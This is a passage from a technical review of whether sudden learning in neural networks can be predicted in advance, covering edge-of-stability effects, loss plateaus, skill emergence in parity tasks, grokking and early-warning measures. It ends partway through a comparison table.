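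Central flows are one way to separate the two effects. The loss along the central flow falls smoothly, and Cohen and colleagues call it a "hidden progress metric" for gradient descent. But it measures progress on the whole training set, so it does not show which skill is improving.

The learning rate also limits which solutions a network can settle in. In the two-weight example, a network can settle on the correct output of 2 when trained at η = 0.4 but not at η = 0.6. A similar limit would keep a larger network from acquiring a skill only if every solution with that skill were too sharp. Predicting this would require comparing the sharpness of solutions with and without the skill. The experiments on real networks described above measured the loss, the sharpness and sometimes overall accuracy, but not any specific skill.

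*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites *Learning Threshold Neurons via the "Edge of Stability"* (Ahn and colleagues, 2023), which links the edge of stability to hidden units that respond only when their input passes a certain level. Such a unit could be part of many skills, so learning one would not by itself amount to gaining a capability.

Some evidence links this instability to overall accuracy. Kalra and colleagues found that networks which reached the edge of stability tended to classify new CIFAR-10 images better, and Damian and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved generalisation in one standard setting. However, both studies varied the learning rate, which changes much else about training besides the final sharpness, and Kalra and colleagues also varied the starting weights. In their 2021 study, Cohen and colleagues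 explicitly make no claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

Sharpness may be a better indicator of how much a network has to learn. Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network at η = 0.01 on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images. Sharpness reached the threshold with more than 1,000 images but stayed below it with 100 or 200. They suggest treating sharpness as a measure of complexity. Such a measure could rise as a network learns more without showing what it has learned, so experiments would need to test separately whether changes in the Hessian precede a particular skill.

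Changes in the learning rate can also suddenly destroy performance. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, briefly raised the learning rate while three reinforcement learning algorithms were learning to control a simulated running animal. One algorithm's performance collapsed permanently, while the other two remained stable. In their wider tests, which included language models, a combined measure of the training state drifted before performance collapsed. They identified this drift only in retrospect and do not claim it can predict a collapse. They obtained the measure from records of training runs, not from the 2/η threshold.

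## Have onset analyses predicted abrupt learning in small, controlled tasks?

In small tasks with a known solution, onset analyses have correctly predicted the order in which networks learn components and the height of each plateau. They have predicted timing less well, because predicting when the loss will drop usually requires knowing the random starting weights or fitting a constant to a finished run. Some transformers trained on small tasks also go through plateaus whose length no one has yet derived from a growth rate.

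### Regression from examples in the input

In-context learning is the ability of language models to pick up a new task from a few examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyses how training produces a simple form of it. Each input sequence contains N pairs of x and y, followed by one more x for which the model has to predict y. Each sequence uses its own randomly chosen linear function to map x to y, so the model has to infer the function from the pairs.

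A layer of linear attention summarises the pairs in a vector β, the average of yx. Its prediction for the last input x_q is

ŷ = Σ vᵢβᵀUᵢx_q,

where the sum runs over the heads, vᵢ is a head's value weight, and Uᵢ is a matrix that merges its key and query weights. Each term contains a product of two trainable quantities, and Zhang and colleagues show that the layer trains exactly like a two-layer linear network. Because it has a single output, only one mode grows. The growth rate is ‖Λ²‖, where Λ is the covariance matrix of x and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The theory therefore predicts one plateau and one drop. In units of time that absorb the learning rate, the escape time is about

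ln(1/w)/‖Λ²‖,

where w is the starting size of each layer's weights.

For four independent inputs of variance 1, the growth rate is 2, so weights that start at w = 0.01 escape at about t = 2.3. Zhang and colleagues also derived the whole S-shaped curve for such inputs. With 31 pairs in each sequence, the curve reaches half its final height at t = 2.4 and takes 1.1 units of time to climb from 10 to 90 percent. The formula gives both the timing and the abruptness of the drop without any fitted constant. Simulations showed the single drop, but as with Saad and Solla's curves, the agreement tests only the approximations.

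The early growth poorly predicts the final solution. Suppose the four inputs have variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. During the plateau, the model's coefficients for them grow in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1, because the growing mode points along Λ². In the trained model, the order is reversed, with coefficients of 2.2, 2.9, 4.2 and 7.4, because regression divides by each input's variance.

### One drop for each direction

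Real transformers keep the key and query weights separate. If each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, its contribution becomes vβᵀk·qᵀx_q. This product has three small factors instead of two, so the head's weights grow at a rate quadratic in their size.

For D inputs, Zhang and colleagues found 2^D functions at which training can stand still, one for every subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. From small weights, the model passes near only D + 1 of them, because it learns the directions one at a time, largest variance first. On each plateau it performs principal component regression, fitting y using only the directions of largest variance.

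The loss on each plateau can be calculated from the variances and N. The predicted values for the variances above and 31 pairs per sequence are as follows.

| Directions learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.14 |

Zhang and colleagues simulated this case from six sets of random starting weights. The loss dropped four times, and its plateaus matched the predicted levels. With only the data, the theory can therefore predict the order of learning and what the model computes at each stage.

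Predicting when each drop will happen requires more information. Zhang and colleagues reduced the growth of each head to an equation for a single number, and its solutions matched the simulated value weights well. For the same model, *Alternating Gradient Flows* gives a minimum wait before each drop, proportional to 1/(μλ²), where λ is the variance of the next direction and μ is the size of the largest dormant head. If μ were the same each time, the minimum wait would be 16 times as long for the direction with variance 0.1 as for the one with variance 0.4. But μ depends on the random starting weights, so a forecaster would need to know those too.

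The task can be learned without a plateau. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, fixed the value weights and trained only the merged key-query matrix. Training then has no plateau, as in the one-layer linear network.

| Trainable weights | Early growth | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merged key-query only | None | Falls from the first step |
| Value and merged key-query | Exponential | One drop |
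| Value, key and query | Quadratic | One drop per direction |

Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast between one drop and several in attention with softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. They also found that some plateaus become shorter when each head has several key and query vectors. This is likely because these vectors share one value weight. Once a head has learned its first direction, that weight is large, so only two small factors need to grow for the head to learn the next one.

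### The order of frequencies in modular addition

Kunin and colleagues used modular addition, or clock arithmetic, to test whether their algorithm predicts which features a nonlinear network learns first. They encoded each number a as a fixed list of p values, the template, rotated by a places. Given the lists for a and b, the network had to produce the template rotated by a + b places. Its hidden units squared their total input.

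Any template is a sum of waves with different frequencies. Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant unit turns towards a single frequency. While the weights are small, the strongest pull is towards the frequency with the largest magnitude in the template. The pull is proportional to the cube of that magnitude because the template enters the calculation three times, once in each input and once in the target. After the network learns a frequency, the same analysis applies to the rest, so the theory predicts that the network learns frequencies in order of decreasing magnitude.

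The test used p = 20 and a template made of three waves. The loss should fall from 6.56 in the following steps.

| Frequency | Magnitude | Relative pull | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

A network with 18 hidden units, trained on all 400 pairs of numbers, learned the frequencies in this order. By the end, its units had split into groups, one for each frequency. Kunin and colleagues ran their algorithm from the network's starting weights, without fitting any constants, and the strength of each frequency changed in nearly the same way in both. Predicting the order and the loss levels required only the template, but predicting the timing also required the starting weights. Their closed formula gives only the earliest possible time for each drop in loss, because it assumes that units turn to the best direction instantly.

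The test was easy for the theory because each pull was eight times as strong as the next. Most earlier studies of modular addition represent a number as a list of zeros with a single 1. All the frequencies then have the same magnitude, so the theory predicts no order, and the order depends on the starting weights. The experiment also used all 400 pairs for training, which left no unseen sums, so it could not show when a network starts to generalise, the question in grokking.

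### Many parity tasks at once

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained one network on several sparse parities. Part of the input indicates which parity to compute, and the network must find the three relevant bits among 32. Each parity counts as a skill, and skill k occurs with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), so skills with higher k are rarer.

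Their theory replaces the network with a simple model in which the skills are already built in:

f = Σ aₖbₖgₖ.

Here gₖ equals the correct answer on examples of skill k and zero on examples of other skills. The model has to learn only the size of each product aₖbₖ, which follows the same sigmoid curve as in the linear networks. The product's growth rate is proportional to the skill's frequency pₖ, so the time a skill takes to emerge is proportional to 1/pₖ.

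A real network also has to discover the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with a single constant that slows the growth, which they fitted to a network trained on one skill. That network learned 22 times more slowly than the model with built-in skills. They then used the constant to predict how a network with 1,000 hidden units would learn five skills with α = 0.6. In the theory, the five skills emerge at times in the ratio 1 : 3.0 : 5.8 : 9.2 : 13. In at least ten runs, the skills emerged close to the predicted times.

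The theory predicted the abruptness of learning less accurately, because the network took longer to finish learning each skill than the theory's sigmoid curve predicted. Nam and colleagues explain that several hidden units contribute to each skill and grow at different speeds, so the slower ones prolong the end of learning.

They made similar predictions for emergence with the amount of data and with the width of the network, which are differences between finished models. Each prediction needed its own fitted constant:

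| What varies | Constant from the one-skill network | Prediction for five skills | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Growth 22 times slower | Time proportional to 1/pₖ | Slower finish |
| Data | 800 examples of a skill | 1,350 examples in all for the first skill, 17,700 for the fifth | More abrupt than predicted |
| Width | 4 hidden units per skill | 20 units for all five | Large variation between runs |

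The variation with width arose because some networks used their few hidden units for a rare skill and missed a more common one.

These results support predicting when a network will learn the remaining skills from their frequencies, once an experimenter has seen it learn one. The theory does not explain why the first skill takes as long as it does, because a fitted constant accounts for the whole search for the right bits. The same constant works for all five skills only because they are equally hard. A parity of four bits would take longer to find than a parity of three, so it would need a separate constant.

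Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five parities, this time with α = 0.9. They recorded when each skill reached 5 percent of its full strength. Over five runs, these times followed the predicted power law, under which the fifth skill takes about 21 times as long as the first. This suggests the link between frequency and timing does not depend on the two-layer network, although the test covers only the start of each rise.

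### How sudden skills add up to a smooth loss

A network can learn many skills abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly. Suppose there are infinitely many skills, skill k appears in the data with frequency proportional to 1/k², and the strength of each skill follows a sigmoid that starts at 0.1 percent of its final value. If the first skill is half learned at t = 1, skill k is half learned at t = k². The eighth skill accounts for just under 1 percent of the data and is half learned at t = 64. The table shows the loss on the eighth skill and the total loss, each as a percentage of its value for an untrained network.

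| Time | Loss on skill 8 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99 | 13.9 |
| 32 | 94 | 9.8 |
| 64 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 128 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 0 | 3.5 |

The loss on the eighth skill collapses between t = 32 and t = 128. Over the same period the total loss falls by 4.9 points, of which this skill contributes 0.9. The rest comes from other skills at different stages of being learned. The total loss falls by about 29 percent each time t doubles, so it is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

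For frequencies proportional to k^−(α+1), Nam and colleagues derived that the total loss falls as T^(−α/(α+1)), where T is the training time. With α = 1, as in the table, the exponent is −1/2. The loss falls as the same power of the amount of data, and as N^(−α), where N is the number of built-in skills. Large neural networks also have loss curves that follow power laws of this general kind.

A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with skills emerging suddenly, but it is not evidence that they do, because skills that improve gradually could add up to the same curve. A forecaster also cannot tell from the total loss at t = 32 that the eighth skill is about to emerge. Only a separate test of that skill would show this.

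### Does the parity result extend to language models?

In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that many sudden changes in deep networks, including emergent abilities in large language models, arise because layers amplify one another's growth. They call on researchers to study this amplification first in models without nonlinear units, and to consider nonlinear units only where those models fall short.

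Within its limits, the argument for amplification is sound, since transformers also multiply layers of weights together. But the position paper's evidence for emergence is the five-skill figure from the 2024 study, which shows a two-layer network learning parities. That evidence includes no test on a language model.

Several of the parity model's assumptions are also doubtful for language. Each parity example belongs to exactly one skill, but a sentence may draw on grammar, facts and arithmetic together. The 2024 study acknowledges that its model cannot capture complex interactions between skills, and it leaves language tasks to future work. The experimenters also knew the frequency of each parity because they chose it, whereas there is no agreed list of the skills in a body of text.

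A direct test would fix such a list in advance, count how often each skill occurs in the training data, and check whether emergence times are inversely proportional to those counts. Differences in difficulty between skills would break this relation even if the theory of amplification were correct, so the test would also need a measure of difficulty that is independent of when the skills emerge.

The parity model is linear only in the functions gₖ, and each gₖ already includes a solved parity. Treating the model as linear therefore means taking the hardest part of the problem, computing the parities, as given.

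### A plateau that a linear network does not leave

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) designed a task that exposes this difficulty. Each six-character string has K possible four-character answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. A model that ignores the selector can at best give each of the K answers equal probability, which results in a loss of ln K, or about 3.0 for K = 20.

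A four-layer transformer reached a loss of about ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to thousands of steps, and then learned to use the selector. The plateau loss matched ln K to within a few percent for K between 3 and 36. The prediction of ln K comes from probability theory and does not require a growth rate.

A two-layer linear network trained on the same data still had a loss of ln K after 30,000 steps. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to the correct answer depending on how the string and the selector combine. Suppose one string has answers beginning with X for selector 1 and Y for selector 2, while another string has them the other way round. A network that adds a score for the string to a score for the selector can't get all four cases right, just as it can't compute a parity. For such a network, the plateau may be the best it can do. It has the same products of weights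 that explain the delay in linear networks that do learn, but here they don't lead it off the plateau.

Sahasrabudhe tested seven ideas about the plateau and rejected six. The last idea in the table remained undecided because the measurements were numerically unstable.

| Idea | Expected result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from different strings cancel | Longer wait with more strings | No effect |
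| Training has to cross a barrier | Noise shortens the wait | Noise lengthens it |
| The network solves strings one by one | Some solved halfway through the wait | None of 200 |
| Wrong labels break the symmetry | Shorter wait | 16 times longer with 20 percent wrong labels |
| More possible answers prolong the wait | Longer wait for larger K | No effect when the number of examples is fixed |
| A linear network is enough | It leaves the plateau | Still there after 30,000 steps |
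| Curvature depends on K | Ratio of curvatures rises with K | About 10,000 for every K |

The experiment with wrong labels is the weakest of these, since wrong labels also make the task harder, as Sahasrabudhe notes.

The length of the plateau depended on the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether each string had 5 possible answers or 36. Increasing the number of examples from 3,000 to 36,000 lengthened the plateau from 450 steps to 8,750, roughly as the 1.19th power of the number of examples. Sahasrabudhe fitted this exponent to the results and has no explanation for it.

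### Why the curvature did not give the date

Sahasrabudhe also measured the Hessian during the plateau, which allows a direct comparison with the linear theory. For K = 20, the lowest curvature was about −0.005, so the plateau was near a saddle. At the learning rate of 0.001, ordinary gradient descent would need 200,000 steps to increase a component along the direction of lowest curvature by a factor of e, but the observed wait was only about 4,000 steps.

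The discrepancy doesn't refute onset analysis, because the Hessian alone did not determine the growth rate. Sahasrabudhe trained the network with AdamW, a learning rule that enlarges the steps of weights whose recent gradients have been small. The curvature also changed along the plateau. The ratio of the largest curvature to the size of the lowest was 560 at one checkpoint but averaged about 12,100 over the plateau. A forecast would have to include the learning rule and track changes in the growth rate.

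The effect of the learning rate is harder to reconcile with gradient flow, where a higher learning rate means a plateau lasts for fewer steps. Raising the rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 should have shortened the plateau from 2,100 steps to about 315, but the plateau lengthened to 7,550 steps. At 0.005, training failed to converge.

Sahasrabudhe attributes the delay to gradient noise, proposing that it mostly shakes the weights along steeply curved directions and makes it harder for them to settle into the shallow direction that leads out. The results from varying the batch size give this some support. With batches of 32 examples, which make the gradient noisier, the network needed 742,000 examples before the drop, compared with 410,000 with batches of 128. But it needed 512,000 with batches of 512, where the noise was lowest. Changing the learning rate affects both the noise and the step size,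 and Sahasrabudhe has not yet measured the noise along the escape direction.

Most of these results come from single runs, which is a serious limitation for a study of waiting times. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds with the same settings, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22 and 71 percent of its average. For K = 5, the average wait was 2,850 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, 3,250 at 0.007 and 2,183 at 0.01. All three are far longer than the 800 steps of the single run at 0.001, but the wait does not increase steadily with the learning rate.

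Sahasrabudhe found a precursor during the plateau by repeatedly shuffling the selectors between examples and measuring how much this raised the loss. On average, shuffling began to raise the loss about halfway through the plateau. This test needs no finished model, but the experimenter has to know which part of the input the network will learn to use. The reported timings are not fully consistent. For K = 20, the drop comes near step 8,700 in the description of the precursor but at step 3,950 in the main set of runs.

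The drop was less sudden than it looks on the loss curve. For K = 10, the share of strings on which the network was mostly correct rose from under 5 percent to over 80 percent between about steps 1,400 and 2,400. This rise took roughly half as long as the whole wait.

In a version of the task with two selectors, the first narrowed 20 answers down to 4 and the second picked one of those. The transformer's loss fell straight from ln 20 to nearly zero, without the pause at an intermediate loss that would occur if it learned one selector at a time. This differs from the staircase in linear networks.

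### What changes inside a transformer during a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu looked for the part of a transformer that delays learning. In their main task, the model must copy the first of 16 numbers and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The model has one layer with a single head of linear attention and is trained on new examples at every step.

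On the plateau, the model already copies the first number correctly, but it gets most of the sums wrong and tends to repeat itself, with about 80 percent of its output numbers matching the next one. Its internal states at different output positions also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 would mean exactly parallel). Neither effect is present at the start of training. The repetition develops within about 50 steps, so a linearisation around the starting weights would describe a state that the model soon leaves.

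Between steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly moves, but attention shifts steadily towards the pairs of numbers that the model has to add. Gopalani and Hu tested whether this shift controls the length of the plateau by changing the model during training:

| Change | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct positions by 10 | Shorter |
| Multiply it by 0.5 or 0.2 | Longer |
| Start with the final attention pattern and keep it fixed | No clear plateau |
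| Start with the final weights of the later feed-forward layer and keep them fixed | Plateau remains |
| Start with the final input and output embeddings and keep them fixed | Plateau remains |

These experiments are good evidence that slow learning of attention causes the plateau. They show which weights to follow, but they don't provide a growth rate or predict when the plateau will end. The interventions and the progress measure also rely on the correct attention pattern, which Gopalani and Hu knew from the task. Why attention develops so slowly is still unknown. Gopalani and Hu note that existing saddle-to-saddle theories of transformers assume diagonal attention matrices and starting weights close to zero.

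The type of repetition depends on the task. When the model had to output running totals in which neighbouring numbers always differed, it still used only a few distinct numbers during the plateau. When the correct output was the first number repeated, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetition seems easy for a transformer to learn, which may explain why it appears before the harder part of the task.

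Gopalani and Hu found the same signs of collapse early in the training of language models. In four Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity of the internal states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, it was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest saved checkpoint, and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not link the end of the collapse to the emergence of any particular skill.

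## Can the delay before grokking be predicted from early training?

In grokking, a network fits its training set before its accuracy on unseen examples rises from a plateau, so the training loss does not indicate that the rise is coming. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022, in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that such a transformer had learned for modular addition. The algorithm represents each number as waves of a few frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. Knowing this algorithm let them measure how much of it was present earlier in training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) explains that these measures change continuously and distinguish between memorisation, the formation of the general algorithm and the removal of the memorised solution.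 The network was therefore making progress while its test accuracy stayed flat. But Nanda and colleagues had to analyse a fully trained network to know what to measure, so their measures did not forecast grokking.

### Unstable by step 40

An onset analysis identifies when an instability begins, but if the instability grows slowly, the visible change can come much later. Yang's grokking runs are an extreme example of this delay.

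Yang trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 97, usually on 30 percent of the possible sums. Yang tracked the hidden states with a probe of the kind described earlier, whose cluster centres can separate once its precision β exceeds β_c. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Setting | β passes β_c at step | Network generalises at step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 1 | 37 | 8,900 |
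| Weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| Weight decay 0 | 36 | Not within 50,000 |
| Weight decay 1, modulus 113 | 39 | 6,633 |
| Weight decay 1, half of all sums | 54 | 1,250 |

The step at which β passes β_c does not predict when a run will generalise. It was almost the same for delays of 8,900 and 38,150 steps, and the runs that passed β_c last generalised first. The ratio β/β_c is no better a predictor. It ended at about 90 in the runs with weight decay 1 and at about 430 in the runs without weight decay, which did not generalise.

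Weight decay is far more informative. Across six values from 0.1 to 1, the delay was roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together can predict the transition as early as step 100, thousands of steps before test accuracy starts to rise.

But all the timing in that forecast comes from the weight decay, which the experimenter chooses before training, and from two constants fitted to finished runs. Yang does not claim to derive the escape time from the theory. The fit also fails when another setting changes. For weight decay 1, it predicts a wait of about 9,000 steps, seven times the actual wait in runs trained on half of all sums. The crossing therefore indicates at most that a change has become possible, and strictly speaking only a change in the probe.

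It is also unclear whether the three runs without weight decay would have generalised with more training. Yang stopped them after 50,000 steps, whereas the runs with weight decay 0.1 needed 147,000 on average.

In the linear networks described earlier, weight decay slowed growth, but here it speeds up generalisation. One explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the training set equally well, and weight decay slowly moves the network towards those with smaller weights. Gning and Dohmatob cite a proof by Boursier and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the time this drift takes is inversely proportional to the weight decay. That would give an exponent of −1, fairly close to Yang's −1.23.

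### Drift or a jump over a barrier?

Grokking might instead be a first-order transition, like the freezing of supercooled water. In such a transition, the old state remains stable against small disturbances, and the system leaves it only when a random fluctuation carries it over a barrier. If so, an onset analysis of the memorising network would find no direction in which small disturbances grow, as in the jump-like bifurcation with a negative growth rate.

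According to the standard theory of barrier crossing, the average wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Yang also fitted this law to the waiting times, assuming that weight decay lowers the barrier by an amount proportional to the strength of the weight decay.

| Weight decay | Observed wait | Power law | Barrier crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 | 88,238 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 | 67,823 |
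| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 | 52,132 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 | 30,800 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 | 18,197 |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 | 8,263 |

The power law fits better overall, but at a weight decay of 0.2 it is 26 percent too low, so Yang's statement that it is within about 10 percent everywhere is wrong.

This is evidence for drift, but only in these runs. A barrier that depended on weight decay in some other way could produce a different curve. Yang also used the whole training set for every gradient, which removes the batch noise that could push a network over a barrier. The result might differ with small batches.

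### A model with a formula for the delay

Gning and Dohmatob analyse a model that is simple enough to give the delay as a formula. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals εy, so it always reveals the label, but ε is small. The other d inputs are random noise of variance 1 and have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

f = uv·x₁ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d,

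where x₁ is the core feature and the z's are the noise inputs. The core feature's weight is a product of two trainable numbers, so it grows exponentially from a small start. Each noise input has a single weight, which starts learning at once.

The noise inputs don't help classify new examples, but on a limited training set each one correlates slightly with the labels by chance. A rough calculation for 400 examples and 360 noise inputs shows that these correlations are enough to classify about 99.9 percent of the training examples correctly, so the model memorises them first.

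The quantity θ = εuv measures how much of the correct answer comes from the core feature, with θ = 1 meaning all of it. If u and v start out equal, the noise weights soon settle at the values that best fit whatever the core feature leaves unexplained. From then on, θ approximately follows

dθ/dt = 2ερθ(1 − c − θ), with ρ = 1 − d/n and c = λ/(ερ),

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the weight penalty. This is the S-shaped growth of a two-layer linear network, slowed by the factor ρ. Memorising delays the core feature because the noise weights have already removed most of the error that would drive its growth.

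In the example, ρ is 0.1, so linearising around small initial weights would overestimate the growth rate of the core feature tenfold. The right place to linearise is the memorising solution, which is a saddle.

Test accuracy depends on θ divided by the length of the vector of noise weights, which is about (1 − θ)√(d/(n − d)). To reach a given accuracy, θ has to exceed some level δ. For 95 percent accuracy in the example, δ is 0.83. If θ starts at θ₀, the plateau lasts for a time of about

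T = 1/(2ερ(1 − c)) · ln[(1 − c − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − c − δ))].

With ε = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.01 and no weight penalty, the first factor is 500 and the logarithm is 6.2, so T is about 3,100. The next table shows this case.

| Time | θ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 2,500 | 0.60 | 69% |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 3,500 | 0.92 | 99.99% |

The ratio θ/(1 − θ) grows by a factor of e every 500 units of time throughout, although test accuracy barely changes for the first 2,000. Anyone who could measure the ratio at t = 1,000 could therefore predict when accuracy will rise. At t = 2,300 the model has learned half of the core feature, but its test accuracy is only 63 percent because the noise weights still interfere.

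Changing the settings can lengthen the delay or prevent generalisation altogether:

- A weight penalty of 0.0001 lengthens the plateau from 3,100 to about 3,900. Under a penalty, θ settles at 1 − c, so any penalty above about 0.00017 keeps the model from ever reaching 95 percent.
- With 380 noise inputs instead of 360, the plateau lasts about 6,600. The core feature grows half as fast, and the noise weights are larger.
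- With more noise inputs than training examples and no penalty, the noise fits the labels perfectly. No error remains to drive the core feature, and test accuracy ends near chance.

Gning and Dohmatob simulated the model on finite training sets, and the observed times agreed with the formula whenever the model reached the target. They also confirmed that the delay grows in proportion to ln(1/θ₀). Their model groks without weight decay, and adding weight decay only delays or prevents generalisation. Yang's finding that more weight decay shortens the delay therefore does not hold in general.

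The formula can provide the most demanding kind of forecast because the experimenters planted the core feature and know its strength. Networks that learn parity or modular addition must first construct the useful feature, a step that Gning and Dohmatob leave to future work.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues (2024) explained grokking as a move out of the kernel regime. According to Gning and Dohmatob's summary, the network first fits the training set with little change to its initial features, and generalises later, after learning better ones. On this account, the delay depends on how fast the features change and how well the initial features matched the target. Lyu and colleagues proved that large starting weights combined with a small weight decay can cause such a switch.

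Gning and Dohmatob suggest that this switch and the delay in their own model may both come from a fast process followed by a slow one. The two accounts can still differ on how starting weights affect the delay. Large weights tend to keep a network in the kernel regime, which makes a delay more likely, whereas a larger starting weight on the core feature shortens the delay. A forecaster would need to know which weights are large as well as their overall size.

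### Xu's curvature alarm

Other researchers have looked for warning signs in networks that have to find the useful features themselves. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, the experimenter takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to the starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step lengths, is the "commutator defect". It is zero if the gradients don't change as the weights change, and it can be large where the loss is strongly curved.

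Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. In 12 runs on four modular operations, it went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 percent, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

Xu then varied the learning rate. Across 43 runs, the lead time between the alarm and grokking grew as the total time to grokking raised to the power 1.27. The lead time was 43 percent of the total at a learning rate of 0.001 and 95 percent at 0.00003.

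A longer lead gives more warning of grokking but doesn't predict its timing more precisely. Between those two learning rates, the time to grokking rose about fiftyfold, from 2,700 steps to 136,000, while the alarm moved only from about step 1,600 to step 8,000. The power law alone can't predict when grokking will follow an alarm either, because using it requires already knowing the time to grokking.

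Two of the six operations that Xu tested never led to generalisation. In those runs, the defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its starting value, well past the tenfold threshold in the alarm rule. It eventually rose at least 500-fold in runs that grokked, but the two groups looked alike early in training. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for grokking. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate.

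Xu's follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), applies the same alarm rule to two new tasks, so it tests the threshold more fairly. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply the brackets in a string are nested. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and Xu detected no alarm in the twelfth. The exponents were 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck.

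In individual runs, the timing of the alarm was a poor guide to when the model would generalise. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001 all set it off at step 200, then generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

The fitted law also fails for long runs. The slowest SCAN run took 115,000 steps to generalise, but the law gives it a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began.

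Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, meaning that none of them generalised. This is not a false-alarm rate, which would measure how often the alarm went off in those runs.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's internal states spread over the available directions. They calculate the share pₖ of the total variance that lies along each eigenvector of the states' covariance matrix, and from these shares the entropy

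H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln d,

where d is the number of directions. H is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if a single direction has all of it.

On modular arithmetic, H fell below 0.609 in all ten random seeds before the network generalised, an average of 1,020 steps earlier. In a network with 128 directions, 0.609 corresponds to variance spread evenly over about 19 of them. Truong and colleagues present this threshold as an empirical finding. It was 0.655 on a task about combining permutations, so someone working on a new task would not know in advance which value to use.

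They also fitted a formula that predicts the time remaining before generalisation from the distance between H and its threshold. The formula accounts for 54 percent of the variation in that time. Its forecasts come 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95 percent interval of ±6,000 steps, so a forecast with the average lead time puts generalisation about 6,400 to 18,400 steps away.

An intervention by Truong and colleagues supports the link between entropy and grokking. Mixing the internal states to stop the entropy from falling delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. However, entropy collapse, like Xu's defect, can occur without grokking, as it did in simpler networks without attention.

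### An alarm with a measured error rate

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report false alarms along with lead times. They record the log-probability that a transformer assigns to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, and summarise the distribution of these values with 19 quantiles to get a snapshot of the network. They then fit a linear rule to each short stretch of training that maps each snapshot to the next.

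Unlike an onset analysis, the method treats the failure of a linear description, measured by the error of this fit, as the warning sign. It raises an alarm when the error exceeds ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose these values by rule of thumb and did not tune them on the test runs.

They tested the alarm on 17 modular-addition runs with new random seeds, 5 of which grokked. It went off in 4 of those 5, a median of 1,068 steps before grokking, but also in 6 of the 12 runs that did not grok. Of the runs that triggered it, 40 percent grokked, compared with 29 percent of all the runs.

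With other thresholds, reducing false alarms means missing more grokking runs. A simple fivefold threshold detects all five grokking runs but gives false alarms in 11 of the other 12 runs. A twentyfold threshold gives false alarms in only 3 but detects only 2 of the grokking runs. The chosen rule's results also depend on the sample of runs. On an earlier set of seeds, it produced almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

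Wang and colleagues report that their score ranks a grokking run above a non-grokking one about 93 percent of the time. That figure measures how well the score ranks whole runs, not how reliable a warning is when it first appears.

| Measure | Tasks | Lead time in steps | False alarms | Threshold fixed in advance? |
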